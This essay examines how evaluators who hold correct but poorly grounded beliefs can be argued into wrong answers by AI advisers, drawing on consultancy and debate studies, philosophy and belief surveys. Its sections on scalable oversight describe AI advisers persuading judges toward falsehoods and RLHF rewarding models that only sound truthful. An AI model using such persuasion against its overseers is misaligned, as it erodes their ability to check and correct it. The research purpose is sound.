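# Why evaluators with correct but shallowly held beliefs are easily argued out of them

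## What it means to hold a correct belief without reasons of one's own

An evaluator, or overseer, is a person or an AI model that judges whether an AI system's answer or argument is correct. Developers use evaluators' verdicts to train AI models and to check them before release. Evaluators learn most of what they know from other people, so they often hold a correct view without knowing why it is correct. The reliability of their verdicts depends partly on whether they keep such a view when an AI system argues against it.

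Suppose a woman who checks medical answers for a living reads the claim that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently improves the prognosis of patients in hospital with COVID-19. The claim is one of 121 about the disease selected for testing human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). She correctly marks it false, but when a colleague asks why, she can say only that doctors dropped the drug years ago.

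An AI model then argues that the claim is true. It describes a hospital where patients who got the drug died less often, explains how the drug might keep the virus out of cells, and says the trials were disappointing because doctors gave the drug too late. Someone who knew the subject would reply that the hospital's doctors chose whom to treat, so the treated patients may have had better chances to begin with, and that large randomized trials found no benefit. She doesn't know enough to make either reply, so she can only keep her correct answer without being able to defend it, or change it to a wrong one.

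### Correctness, confidence, grounds and resistance

People often confuse four properties of a belief like hers. Whether it is correct depends on the drug, not on her. Her confidence is how sure she feels, which experimenters usually measure as a number from 0 to 100. Her grounds are the reasons she can state and the replies she can give to objections. Her resistance is whether she keeps her answer after someone argues against it, which nobody can observe beforehand.

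Confidence, understanding and resistance to argument can each be high while another is low. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people whether sinks generally drain clockwise in the Southern hemisphere and counterclockwise in the Northern. A person may say with complete confidence that they don't, because a teacher once called it a myth, without knowing that the Earth's rotation is far too weak to set the direction of water in a basin. A physics student who can calculate the size of the effect may still hesitate. Someone with a false theory about the pandemic may have twenty reasons ready and give way on none of them. Resistance is therefore poor evidence of understanding, since stubbornness and inattention also produce it.

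A belief is shallowly held if its holder can give few reasons for it and few replies to objections, however confident they are. A belief is held on trust if a person accepts it because others hold or assert it, not because they know the grounds for it. Beliefs held on trust are usually shallow, but a belief can have either property without the other. A campaign volunteer may take a vaccine's safety on trust and still have memorized a page of replies to objections. A retired engineer may once have worked out why a design fails but now remember only the conclusion. The extreme case is the cultural truism, a belief so widely shared that its holders have hardly ever heard it attacked.

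Researchers' labels sometimes don't show whether a judge has reasons for a correct belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call judges "grounded" if they start out with the correct general belief about a topic and "erroneous" if they start out with the incorrect one. A judge who picks the right statement for no reason can therefore still be labeled "grounded".

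A contrarian is someone who rejects the view that most relevant experts hold on a subject. Rahman and colleagues call such people "skeptical". They applied the label to people who believed that the COVID-19 virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work, and compared them with judges who held mainstream scientific views. They sorted people by their beliefs, not by how well they could defend them. These beliefs don't settle who is right about a particular claim, and a contrarian may well be right about one that someone with mainstream views gets wrong. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a person who correctly believes that masks protect against COVID-19 but misjudges a claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

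### Why evaluators' verdicts matter

People can often recognize a good answer to an open question, even though nobody can write down a formula for one. Developers use this ability in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people will prefer, then adjusts the original model to score well on those predictions. Human judgments also go into safety filters, benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behavior.

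Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in a June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) that it uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. In its trials of how much Claude Mythos 5 could help people plan chemical or biological attacks, outside experts graded what the participants produced.

An evaluator who gives up correct answers can do more damage than one bad verdict. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF will teach a model to sound truthful without necessarily being so. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how the problem could compound when a tired overseer approves a plan because its rationale reads fluently. The developer counts the approval as a success,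 and training then favors confident summaries that are easy to skim. An overseer with shallow beliefs could make the same mistake without being tired, because they have little to check the rationale against. Using AI models as evaluators does not remove the difficulty, because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, machine labels can be brittle or exploitable.

### Consultancy and debate

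Researchers mainly use two kinds of test to study how evaluators respond to argument. In one, called consultancy, an AI adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and a judge decides which answer is correct. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a worst-case version of RLHF, at first with human advisers as well as AI ones. Their judge saw a question with two possible answers, and the adviser had an even chance of being assigned the correct one. The judge questioned the adviser until ready to decide.

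The adviser's even chance of being assigned the correct answer makes consultancy a harsher test than ordinary use, since a chatbot may well be right more than half the time, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Its advantage is that a judge who always agrees with the adviser will score only about 50%. The experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead use an "open" form, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy, and that models increasingly give users arguments the users could not have produced themselves.

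*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents give opposing answers, then take turns making short statements to persuade a human judge, who picks one winner. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because each agent has a motive to bring up whatever the other leaves out. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

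In a consultancy where the adviser defends the drug, the woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim has to come up with any reply herself. In a debate, a second adviser can tell her about the randomized trials, but she still has to recognize that this reply is better than the argument it answers. Debate therefore makes up for an evaluator's lack of reasons only if she can follow the exchange.

A judge's prior beliefs depend on the material. Michael and colleagues asked judges about fictional stories they had not read, so that they could not answer from prior knowledge. That design isolates the effect of the arguments, but it leaves no earlier belief for an adviser to overturn. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because people already have strong views about it. They recorded each judge's answer and confidence, let the judge question the advisers over three rounds, and then asked again.

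### Counting changes of mind in both directions

A before-and-after design like this reveals two kinds of change. A harmful reversal is a change from a correct answer to a wrong one after the evaluator hears arguments, and a beneficial reversal is a change from wrong to correct.

In one consultancy session printed by Rahman and colleagues, a judge started out believing, correctly and with a confidence of 75, a claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus. The adviser argued that the real danger was poor ventilation. The judge objected by asking whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The adviser agreed that they can recirculate air, but denied that this spread infection and again blamed poor ventilation. The judge raised no further objection and ended on the wrong answer with a confidence of 100. This judge had a fair reason for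 the correct belief but dropped it after one exchange.

In the other session, a judge leaned weakly, with a confidence of 20, toward the false claim that observational studies had found eye protection to make no difference to transmission. The adviser cited a review of 172 such studies, and the judge moved to the correct answer with a confidence of 90. This judge held mainstream views, while the judge who gave up a correct answer was a skeptic.

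An experimenter has to count both the cases where an adviser defends a falsehood and those where it defends the truth. In an invented example, four judges each mark 100 claims true or false, and each gets 60 right and 40 wrong. An adviser then argues against every answer, so for each judge it defends a falsehood in 60 cases and the truth in 40.

| Judge | Correct answers kept | Harmful reversals | Beneficial reversals | Wrong answers kept | Correct at the end | Discernment (points) |
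|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Always gives in | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Weighs arguments well | 54 | 6 | 28 | 12 | 82 | 60 |
| Weighs arguments badly | 42 | 18 | 16 | 24 | 58 | 10 |

The judge who never changes an answer has no harmful reversals but is useless as a judge of argument, because those 60 answers were already correct before the adviser began. Of the four judges, the one who always gives in has the most beneficial reversals but the lowest score.

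Discernment is how much more readily a person moves toward true claims than toward false ones. In the table, it equals the share of wrong answers the judge corrected minus the share of correct answers the judge gave up. The judge who weighs arguments well corrected 28 of 40 wrong answers (70%) and gave up 6 of 60 correct ones (10%), for a discernment of 60 percentage points. The immovable judge and the pliable one both score zero. Jones and colleagues measure nearly the same thing from the adviser's side as a "truth advantage", which is how much more often an adviser succeeds when its assigned answer is true than when it is false.

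The judge who weighs arguments badly still has some discernment, but starts with 60 correct answers and finishes with 58 because there are more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct at the start, *h* the share of those that the judge abandons, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects. The share correct at the end is *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*b*, which exceeds *p* only if *b*/*h* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). To improve, a judge who starts with 60% correct must therefore have a *b* more than 1.5 times as large as *h*, and one who starts with 90% correct needs a *b* more than 9 times as large. People who share the consensus on a well-studied subject will often start with more correct answers, so they can lose more by listening even if they weigh arguments as well as anyone else.

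Such counts are harder to interpret in real experiments. Eighteen harmful reversals are 18% of all 100 cases but 30% of the 60 answers that began correct, and Rahman and colleagues report both types of figure. Consultants sometimes agree with the judge, which gives the judge little reason to switch, so comparisons between groups of judges are fair only if consultants opposed them equally often. The counts also leave out a judge whose confidence falls from 95 to 55, though one more argument might be enough to reverse that judge's answer.

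Some reversals come from guessing. Jones and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person with confidence *c*, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2. Someone entirely unsure would then switch half the time without any persuasion, and someone certain would never switch by chance. If people with few reasons also tend to be less confident, some of their reversals will come from doubt they already had rather than from the adviser's arguments.

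### Three questions

The cleanest test of whether shallowly held correct beliefs are easier to overturn would compare people who give the same correct answer with the same confidence and differ only in the reasons they can state. It would also have to check how readily they change their minds when they start out wrong, since a person with many reasons may be harder to move in either direction.

People who share the consensus may be more exposed to a persuasive AI than contrarians are. Rahman and colleagues found that a single adviser talked mainstream judges out of more correct answers than it did skeptical judges. Shallow grounds for their beliefs are one possible cause, but mainstream judges might also put more trust in anything that cites studies the way an expert would.

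A company that hires overseers because they pass a test of correct answers will hire both the woman from the hydroxychloroquine case and a pharmacologist who could have defended the same verdict, and it cannot tell them apart by their scores.

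## Arguments for and against expecting such beliefs to fail

The problem of telling two such people apart by their results goes back at least to Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larisa with a man who has never traveled it but has a correct opinion about which way it goes. Both will lead travelers to Larisa, so Socrates concludes that true opinion guides action as well as knowledge does. Meno then asks why anyone should prize knowledge more highly.

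Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures could supposedly walk. A statue is worth a great deal if it is tied down, but little otherwise, because it runs away. True opinions also do good while they stay, but they slip away until a person "makes them fast with causal reasoning", which means working out why they are true. They then become lasting knowledge.

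Plato doesn't say what drives an untied opinion away, and it could be forgetting as easily as argument. But his example of the road to Larisa can be extended to argument. Suppose a stranger at a fork insists that the other road is the right one. A man who has made the journey can reply that he remembers a bridge on this one. A man who merely has a correct opinion can only repeat the opinion the stranger is disputing. Socrates offers his explanation of how knowledge differs from right opinion as a conjecture, and claims to know only that they differ.

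In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill set a stricter standard than Socrates, who wanted people to know why a belief is true. Mill also wanted them to know the case against it. He wrote that someone may have good reasons that nobody has refuted, but if they cannot refute the opposing reasons, or don't even know what those are, they have "no ground for preferring either opinion". Even a pharmacologist meets this standard only after hearing the best arguments for the drug.

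Mill also explained why people seldom notice the gap. People who are used to having some of their opinions disputed still place complete confidence in the ones that everyone around them shares. The less they trust their own judgment, the more they rely on "the world", which in practice means their own party, sect or church.

In the same chapter, Mill predicted that when opponents get a hearing, beliefs held without conviction tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument". But he allowed that a true belief might instead persist as a prejudice, immune to argument. He thought a rational being should not hold a truth this way, although a person who did would show no harmful reversals in any count.

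### Williamson's burglar and his critics

The philosopher Timothy Williamson gave a more precise version of Plato's claim in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). He argues that people whose cognitive faculties are in good order are more likely to believe something tomorrow if they know it today than if they merely have a true belief about it. A belief that is merely true may rest on a false one, and its holder may give it up on discovering the mistake. There may also be plenty of misleading evidence nearby that the holder has not yet encountered. Williamson accepts that such evidence can sometimes destroy knowledge too. He specifies that the person's faculties must be in good order to exclude dogmatists, who may hold on to a mere belief longer than anyone holds on to knowledge.

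Williamson's best-known example is a burglar who ransacks a house all night, though every extra hour raises the risk of capture. Logins (2021), in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, quotes the passage and defends it. The natural explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. If he had merely had a true belief, it might have rested only on a tip that the diamond was under the bed, when it was actually in a drawer. After looking under the bed and finding nothing, he would probably have given up his true belief and gone home, because the tip supporting it was false.

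An evaluator, like the burglar, can hold a correct belief for a false reason. If she rejects the claim about hydroxychloroquine because she thinks every country banned the drug, she may drop the correct verdict when an adviser shows her that this is false. But the woman in the earlier example has a true reason, that doctors stopped using the drug. Her belief is shallow but doesn't rest on a mistake, so the burglar's false tip is a poor model for it.

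Williamson's example of a visitor at the door is closer to the evaluator's situation. You are at home and decide not to answer. A visitor who knows you are in will probably take offence, while one who merely believes it, correctly, is more likely to conclude that you are out. Your silence is misleading evidence, like an adviser's argument for a false answer.

Magnus and Cohen (2003) criticize this example in *Williamson on knowledge and psychological explanation*. They argue that if two visitors are equally confident, the silence alone should discourage both equally, whether or not they have knowledge. The visitors' reactions differ only when they reconsider why they believed you were in, because a visitor who merely believed it may then find that he had reasoned badly. Magnus and Cohen doubt that anyone could show that this difference is large without inventing implausibly exact probabilities.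 They also argue that a true belief able to survive scrutiny would explain the visitor's anger as well as knowledge.

Magnus and Cohen make the same reply to a case in which a celebrity commits a murder in front of witnesses. She hunts down those who know she did it, because witnesses who merely believe it would falter under cross-examination. Magnus and Cohen point out that any witness who can hold up in court is a danger to her, whether he knows she did it or just persistently believes it. Logins answers that substitutes for knowledge, such as persistent belief, seem to match it only when they implicitly refer to it.

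McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, raises a different objection. On Williamson's account, a person doesn't know something if they could easily have been wrong about it. McGlynn imagines a burglar whose belief is confident, true and not based on anything false, but could easily have been false. He sees no reason why this burglar would leave any earlier than one who knew. A reader objected that a belief could easily have been false only because of some further defect, which might well affect what the burglar does. McGlynn replied with a case from the philosophers Neta and Rohrbaugh, in which a man drinks pure water beside a lottery winner who would have poisoned it if she had lost. The man could easily have been mistaken about the water, though nothing is wrong with him or his glass.

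The critics have the stronger argument when the aim is to choose evaluators. An adviser's argument acts on the reasons a person has in mind, and those reasons protect the belief equally well whether or not a philosopher would call it knowledge. However, saying that a belief is "able to survive scrutiny" comes close to restating that it will last. Magnus and Cohen say that a theory of why beliefs persist would fill this gap. Until someone supplies one, their substitute can't be used to identify a resistant evaluator in advance.

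### The case for deferring to experts

Hardwig (1985) notes in *Epistemic Dependence* that he believes many things without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He struggled with freshman calculus and suspects he could never follow the evidence for relativity. He still considers his belief in it rational, because he has good reasons to think that physicists have good reasons for it. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as their culture came to know more, since no one can check more than a fraction of that knowledge.

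Hardwig distinguishes these reasons from evidence. A layman's reasons help show that the expert knows what he is talking about, but they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself. In Hardwig's example, two experts disagree about a claim, and a layman who accepts it only because one of them vouches for it has nothing of his own that counts against the other expert's evidence. The woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim is in this position with an AI adviser.

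Hardwig agrees with Mill that the evaluator cannot meet the argument, but he thinks she has no duty to try. Rationality, in his view, "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". People who insisted on judging everything for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than people who relied on experts. A patient whose doctors disagree should not make his own diagnosis, even after reading up on his illness. A layman may stumble on a devastating objection to an expert's view, but only someone with the expert's training can recognize it as devastating. By this reasoning, an evaluator who hears a new argument for the drug should take it to a specialist and keep her verdict in the meantime.

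This advice is harder to follow if the AI system may be the better expert. An evaluator who has good reason to think a model's answer is well supported would then have grounds to defer to it. In a consultancy, the evaluator lacks those grounds because the model is assigned the answer it defends, but a person using a chatbot at work cannot be sure whether they have them.

Deference also suits an evaluator's job poorly. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, argues that thinking for oneself remains an appropriate ideal for people who serve as experts, even if it is a poor one for everyone else. Developers use evaluators in much the same role. If ten evaluators defer to a single authority, the developer gets only one opinion from all ten.

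Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) defends a blunter policy of rejecting some arguments even when they seem convincing. As a young man, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, until the replies to the rebuttals persuaded him too. He stopped going back and forth after reading other crackpots, who each seemed to have practically proved a theory. Their theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him had to be wrong. He concluded that in ancient history, finding an argument convincing gave him no reason to think it was right, and he decided to believe the professors. If someone offers him a brilliant argument that the Early Bronze Age was quite different from what historians think, he will agree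 that it makes sense and refuse to change his mind.

Alexander limits his policy of ignoring arguments to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He acknowledges that only people who never learn to ignore arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. The policy also protects whatever a person already believes, and he notes that in some circles it sounds weird to claim that astrology doesn't work.

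Ignoring all contrary arguments leads to the dogmatism paradox, which the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973) and credited to Saul Kripke. Suppose someone knows that a claim is true. All evidence against a true claim is misleading, so this person knows in advance that any evidence against the claim will be misleading. It seems reasonable to ignore evidence known to be misleading. People could then ignore all future evidence against anything they know, which is absurd.

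Harman's solution is that new evidence can destroy knowledge. After seeing it, the person may no longer know the claim, and so may no longer be entitled to dismiss the evidence. The paradox also relies on a closure principle, roughly that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know. *Defeasible Knowledge*, an Oxford dissertation, argues that such principles are in tension with the idea that people can lose knowledge in this way.

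Alexander's policy is not dogmatism, because it has a different basis. He ignores the amateur historian because he cannot tell good arguments from bad ones in that field, and he would presumably follow the professors if they changed their minds. A dogmatist ignores the argument because she is sure of her own conclusion, so she would dismiss a change of mind among the professors as misleading evidence too. An experimenter would see no difference between the two in a single session with an adviser.

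### Three responses to the same five arguments

A calculation shows how much depends on how an evaluator treats arguments. Ann, Ben and Cara are each 95% confident in an answer, which is odds of 19 to 1 in its favor. An advocate for the opposite answer gives each of them the same five arguments. On its face, each argument favors the advocate's side 3 to 1, meaning that a person would be three times as likely to meet an argument that good if the advocate were right as if they were wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, each argument a listener accepts divides their odds by three.

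Ann accepts all five arguments. Her confidence drops from 95% to 86%, then to 68%, 41%, 19% and finally 7%, or odds of 19 to 243. She has changed her answer by the third.

Ben reasons that a skilled advocate would produce five good arguments whichever side was true, so hearing them gives him no evidence and he stays at 95%. Alexander defends his own policy the same way, saying that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, how convincing an argument sounds is not evidence.

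Cara finds a fatal flaw in four of the arguments and gives them no weight. The remaining one cuts her odds to 19 to 3, so she ends at 86%.

If the original answer was correct, Ben is the most accurate and Cara is close behind. If the advocate is right, Ann is the most accurate at 7%, and Ben is still 95% sure of a falsehood. Cara's accuracy then depends on how good her rebuttals are. Sound arguments should be harder to rebut, so she might find a flaw in only one of the five and fall to 19%. But if she is merely good at coming up with replies, she may dismiss four arguments again and stay at 86%.

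Suppose that each of them holds 100 such answers and the advocate opposes every one. If their confidence is accurate, 95 of the answers are correct at the start, but if they are overconfident, perhaps only 60 are.

| Evaluator | Confidence in the first answer if it is correct | Confidence in it if the advocate is right | Correct at the end, from 95 | Correct at the end, from 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
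| Ann, who accepts every argument | 7% | 7% | 5 | 40 |
| Ben, who ignores every argument | 95% | 95% | 95 | 60 |
| Cara, if she rebuts mainly bad arguments | 86% | 19% | 100 | 100 |
| Cara, if she has a reply to everything | 86% | 86% | 95 | 60 |

Ben's policy leaves him with errors he can never discover: 5 if he is as reliable as he thinks, and 40 if he is overconfident. Ann's policy is disastrous against an advocate who opposes everything she believes, but she would do better than Ben with an honest adviser who is right more often than she is.

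Ben's reasoning is strictly correct only if the advocate argues equally well for true and false claims. Suppose the advocate can produce an argument of this quality 90% of the time when right and 80% of the time when wrong. Each argument then favors the advocate's side by 9 to 8, and five of them should lower Ben's confidence to about 91%. Cara might reasonably end a little above 86%, because finding flaws in a capable advocate's best arguments suggests that the advocate had nothing better.

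All these figures assume that the arguments are independent, but an advocate can easily spread one piece of evidence over five arguments. If all five depend on a single hospital's records, together they deserve little more weight than one, and Ann should end near 86% without rebutting any of them. Cara could rebut all five at once by showing that the records are unreliable.

An evaluator with a shallowly held belief can't answer the arguments as Cara does, because she doesn't know the replies. She can act like Ann or like Ben, and the shallowness of her belief doesn't determine which. Plato and Mill are right about her if she feels bound to accept any argument she can't answer. If she follows Hardwig or Alexander, she will keep her correct answers, but the developer will learn nothing from letting her hear the arguments.

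### Why contrarians might resist better

Contrarians may be more like Cara than people with mainstream views are, or only more like Ben. Rahman and colleagues found that a single adviser talked mainstream judges out of more correct answers, which fits either possibility. If the gap remains when researchers compare the share of correct answers each group gives up, it has at least four possible explanations.

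People who reject the consensus often hear their views attacked, while those who share it may go years without defending it. The psychologist William McGuire attributed the ease of overturning cultural truisms to lack of practice and lack of motivation in defending them. Practice might make contrarians better judges of argument in general. Or it might only give them replies that defend their own views, which would protect their mistakes along with their correct answers. Someone who has argued for years that masks don't work, for example, has little ready to say about whether air conditioning spreads droplets.

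Contrarians may simply distrust advisers in general and discount what they say, as Ben does. Alexander suggests that a very clever engineer may have the opposite habit, since he may never have been misled by an argument above his skill level and so may never have learned to be wary of one. Mainstream judges who have done well by trusting articulate, well-referenced sources could be vulnerable for the same reason. General distrust should protect contrarians on every subject, including those on which they have no unusual opinions.

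**Overconfidence.** Surveys suggest that people who reject a scientific consensus often overrate their own knowledge, and a judge who starts out more certain needs more persuading. Three arguments of the kind in the example bring a judge at 95% down to 41%, which changes the answer, but a judge at 99% only to 79%, even though both give the arguments the same weight. The gap between the groups should therefore disappear when researchers compare judges who began with equal confidence.

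A contrarian view can mark someone as a member of a group, so that giving it up would mean losing friends or self-respect. The contrarian would then resist arguments against the group's position and welcome arguments for it, whether or not they are sound. This could make some correct answers easier to overturn. For example, a skeptic who correctly accepts one claim in favor of masks may welcome a reason to drop it.

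| Explanation | Harmful reversals among contrarians, compared with mainstream judges | Beneficial reversals | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice that improves judgment | Fewer | As many or more | The advantage extends to unfamiliar claims |
| Practice that supplies stock replies | Fewer on claims that fit their views | Fewer on claims that fit their views | The advantage disappears on unfamiliar claims |
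| General distrust | Fewer | Fewer | The difference shrinks if they trust the adviser |
| Overconfidence | Fewer | Fewer | The difference disappears at equal starting confidence |
| Identity | Fewer if the correct answer suits the group, more if it doesn't | Fewer if the wrong answer suits the group, more if it doesn't | The result depends on which side the adviser takes |

These causes can operate together, and a person who distrusts experts may well be overconfident too.

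## Surveys and interviews on whether people can justify what they correctly believe

Overseers who can't defend their correct answers are a serious problem for developers only if such overseers are common. Most of the evidence on how often people can't justify what they correctly believe comes from students, children and members of the public, so it applies only indirectly to people who check AI output.

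### Students who believe in electrons

Shtulman (2013), in *Epistemic Similarities Between Students’ Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs*, gave a questionnaire to 140 undergraduates, about half at Harvard and half at Occidental College. It covered six things that scientists accept (black holes, electrons, evolution, fluoride, genes and X-rays) and twelve supernatural ones, including angels, ghosts, God, karma and telepathy. For each, the students said whether it existed, how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7, how many Americans would agree, why they believed in it, and what evidence might change their mind.

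On average, the students accepted 98% of the scientific items and 51% of the supernatural ones. Shtulman and an assistant sorted the students' reasons. They counted a reason as evidence if it mentioned something like an observable property or effect, such as that genes "can be sequenced and manipulated". They counted it as deference if it named only a source, as when a student who believed in black holes wrote, "I trust my physics teacher Mr. Murray". Subjective reasons included intuitions, wishes and personal encounters.

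| Kind of answer | Reasons for scientific beliefs | Reasons for supernatural beliefs | What would change a scientific belief | What would change a supernatural belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 29% | 13% | 30% | 20% |
| Deference to a source | 53% | 41% | 39% | 21% |
| Subjective | 17% | 31% | 10% | 28% |
| No actual reason, or nothing would change it | 1% | 14% | 21% | 30% |

The students were right about almost every scientific item, but fewer than a third of their reasons cited any evidence. Only 22 of the 140 students cited evidence for their scientific beliefs more often than any other kind of reason. Shtulman also defined evidence loosely, counting "learning about Marie Curie and her studies" as evidence for X-rays.

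Students who deferred to a source were about as confident as those who cited evidence. Their confidence was more closely related to how many people they thought agreed with them. Students who gave only some scientific items the top confidence rating estimated public agreement about 1.1 points higher, on a seven-point scale, for those items than for the rest. They were only 7 percentage points more likely to cite evidence for those items, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance, so there may still be a weak link between confidence and evidence. Shtulman notes that the link between confidence and perceived agreement could run in either direction, since people may assume that others share the beliefs they feel sure of.

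Hardwig would not consider it irrational to trust a physics teacher. Shtulman accepts that even scientists must defer to one another, but he doubts that these students chose their authorities carefully. He describes a student who believes in both electrons and angels because he has always been taught that they exist, and who is completely certain of both. The statistical support is modest. Students who often deferred about science also tended to defer about the supernatural, but the correlation was only 0.20. Students overall were also more confident in the scientific items they accepted than in the supernatural ones (6.4 versus 5.2), which suggests that many trusted some sources more than others.

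Some students may also have known more than they wrote. When asked why they believed in evolution, they might have mentioned a textbook without spelling out the fossil evidence in it. Shtulman replies that even a hint of evidence would have counted. Several students told him afterwards that the questionnaire had made them realize how groundless many of their scientific beliefs were.

*Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* (Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo, 2023) reports a more favorable result from three studies with 707 participants in total. In the first study, participants named evidence, and how well a belief makes sense of things, as their main reasons for believing. The two results are compatible, because a person can sincerely say they believe in electrons because of the evidence without being able to describe any.

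### Germs and evolution

Beliefs like these start early, as shown by a 2006 study that Shtulman compares with his own results. The psychologist Paul Harris and colleagues interviewed children aged five and six, who were very sure that germs and oxygen exist and said everyone believes in them. The children were only moderately sure about Santa Claus and God, and said only some people believe in them. When asked for reasons, they tended to assume what they were supposed to justify. They said germs exist because "animals can have germs", and the Tooth Fairy exists because "she visits you when you lose a tooth".

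Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues (2007), in *Imagination and Testimony in the Child’s Construction of Reality*, attribute children's confidence in both kinds of invisible thing to what other people tell them. *Scientific and religious beliefs are primarily shaped by testimony* (2024) argues that even seemingly direct experience often depends on testimony. A child who looks through a microscope, for instance, sees moving specks and needs a teacher to explain that they are bacteria. The woman checking the hydroxychloroquine claim would similarly need someone to explain the trial data if she were given it.

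Surveys need to measure whether people accept evolution separately from whether they understand it. Giraffes, for example, evolved long necks because the animals with longer necks left more offspring. Someone may agree that giraffes descended from animals with shorter necks but think that each generation stretched its neck and passed the gain on to its young. A survey that asks only whether evolution happened will count this person as correct.

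In Shtulman's sample, 96% accepted evolution, with an average confidence of 6.3 out of 7. They thought fewer Americans agreed with them about evolution than about any other scientific item, so they presumably knew that people dispute it. But his questionnaire didn't test whether they understood natural selection. Shtulman observes that researchers had learned a good deal about how students misunderstand adaptation, but much less about why students accept that evolution occurred.

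He cites research from 2008 in which people who better understood how science works were more likely to accept evolution. Metz and colleagues report that people who favored scientific justifications were more likely to endorse evolution without divine involvement, while those who favored religious or intuitive ones were more likely to endorse creationism. Both findings concern people's general ideas about science and about what counts as a good reason. Someone can have sound ideas about both and still be unable to answer a creationist who asks how an eye could evolve in small steps.

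### Evidence and counterarguments

Defending a belief also requires answering objections. Shtulman didn't ask people to do this, but the psychologist Deanna Kuhn did in the interviews she published in *The Skills of Argument* (1991). Her main sample was 160 people, from ninth graders to adults in their sixties (Kuhn, 1993, *Science as Argument*). Some had only a high school education, while others had been to college or, if still at school, were likely to go.

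Kuhn asked participants what causes unemployment, school failure, and prisoners' return to crime. After participants gave a theory, the interviewer asked how they knew it was right and what evidence would convince someone else. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a person who disagreed: "What might they say to show that you were wrong?" (*Counterarguments*, 1991, a chapter of the book). If participants offered only a rival theory, the interviewer asked what evidence that person might use. The interviewer also asked how they would answer such an opponent.

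| What the person could provide | Share of people, averaged over the three topics |
|---|---|
| An alternative theory | about 60% |
| A counterargument to their own theory | about 50% |
| Genuine evidence for their own theory | about 40% |
| A rebuttal that also defended their own theory against the alternative | about 25% |

The skills were less reliable than these averages suggest. Barchfeld and Sodian (2009) report in *Differentiating Theories from Evidence* that only 16% of Kuhn's participants consistently gave genuine evidence. One participant who could offer no counterargument protested that if she knew the evidence against her view, she wouldn't hold it.

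Evidence counted as genuine if it was distinct from the theory and relevant to whether the theory was true, even if it wasn't convincing. Many people gave what Kuhn calls pseudoevidence, a story about how the cause might work. One participant thought that prisoners reoffend because prison gives them attention and security. Asked for evidence, she described how people shun former prisoners until they commit another crime to get back to their cells. The story is plausible, but it doesn't show that this is why prisoners usually reoffend. An AI adviser's account of how hydroxychloroquine might keep a virus out of cells has the same weakness, and someone who treats such stories as evidence would have trouble noticing it.

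Kuhn may have separated mechanisms from evidence too strictly. In a review of her book *The Skills of Argument*, Baron (1992) argues that a mechanism can be real evidence. For example, a claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer becomes more credible if living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets. He also worries that the interview pushed people to defend theories they might have held only loosely, though he notes that most had already thought about the questions and were confident in their answers. As in Shtulman's study, their confidence was unrelated to the quality of their evidence.

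The wording of the question also matters. In *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Reasoning*, Brem and Rips (1995) investigated when people confuse explanations with evidence. Barchfeld and Sodian report that when the same researchers asked people in a 2000 study to imagine the strongest evidence anyone could provide for a theory, 68% gave genuine evidence. But in a study of 151 people aged 22, only half gave arguments based on empirical evidence, even after a series of specific prompts.

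Working in a field didn't seem to help people argue about it. Kuhn also interviewed five parole officers and five teachers, who reasoned no better about crime or schooling than about the other topics. Five graduate students in philosophy did well on all three topics. These groups are too small to prove much, but the main sample showed a similar pattern. People with more education succeeded roughly 25 percentage points more often on each kind of answer, whatever the topic.

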